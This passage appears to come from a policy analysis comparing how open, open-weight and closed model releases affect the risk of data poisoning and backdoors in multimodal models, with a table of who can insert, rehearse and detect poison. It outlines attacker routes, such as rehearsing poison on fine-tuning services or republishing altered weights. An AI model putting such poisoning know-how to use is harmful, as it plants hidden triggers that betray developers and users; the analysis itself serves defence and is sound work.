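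The chapter on open-weight models in *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not discuss data poisoning either. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can reverse a release. They also warn that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, which would include a backdoor. But a November 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, repeats the finding that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites the same finding as evidence that larger datasets do not necessarily dilute poison. The finding is not specific to open models.

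### Four kinds of release

The table compares what each release allows an attacker and a defender to do, assuming that the developer is honest and that all four releases use some outside data.

| Release | Who can insert poison? | Who can prepare it well? | Who can detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | People who supply data, directly or through the web; anyone who republishes an altered copy | Anyone who can afford to rehearse the training | Anyone can search the data, examine the weights and test the model |
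| Open weights only | The same people | Anyone can fit pictures to the encoder, but must guess the data and parts of the recipe | Only the developer can search the data; anyone can examine the weights and test the model |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | People who supply data for the main model; customers and their suppliers for a customer's copy | Outsiders have to use surrogate models, but customers can test poison on their own copies | The company can check everything it holds; customers can check their own examples and test their copy |
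| Closed, without one | People who supply data | Outsiders have to use surrogate models | The company can check everything it holds; outsiders can only test the model |

The first column varies little between rows because it depends more on where the developer gets data than on what the developer publishes. The main added risk with open models is that a stranger can republish an altered copy. Users can guard against this by comparing the file's hash with the original developer's, but many do not.

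Openness helps attackers most in the second column. A fine-tuning service offers some of the same help, since a customer can upload poisoned examples, test the resulting model and revise the examples. Success on a customer's copy would not guarantee success against the company's next main model, which may have a different encoder and far more training data. It would better predict success against another customer of the same service.

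An attacker needs both a way to insert poison and a way to make it work. A hospital that tunes LLaVA-1.5 only on its own scans uses a very well-known encoder, but an outsider can't easily get pictures into its data. If a company keeps its model secret but buys captioned photographs from contractors, a dishonest contractor could insert poison, but would have to guess the encoder or use a trigger that doesn't need to be fitted to it. Developers are most vulnerable when they tune a popular open model, with its published settings, on a small dataset that anyone can add to. They could remove much of the risk by controlling who contributes, and could still publish the finished model.
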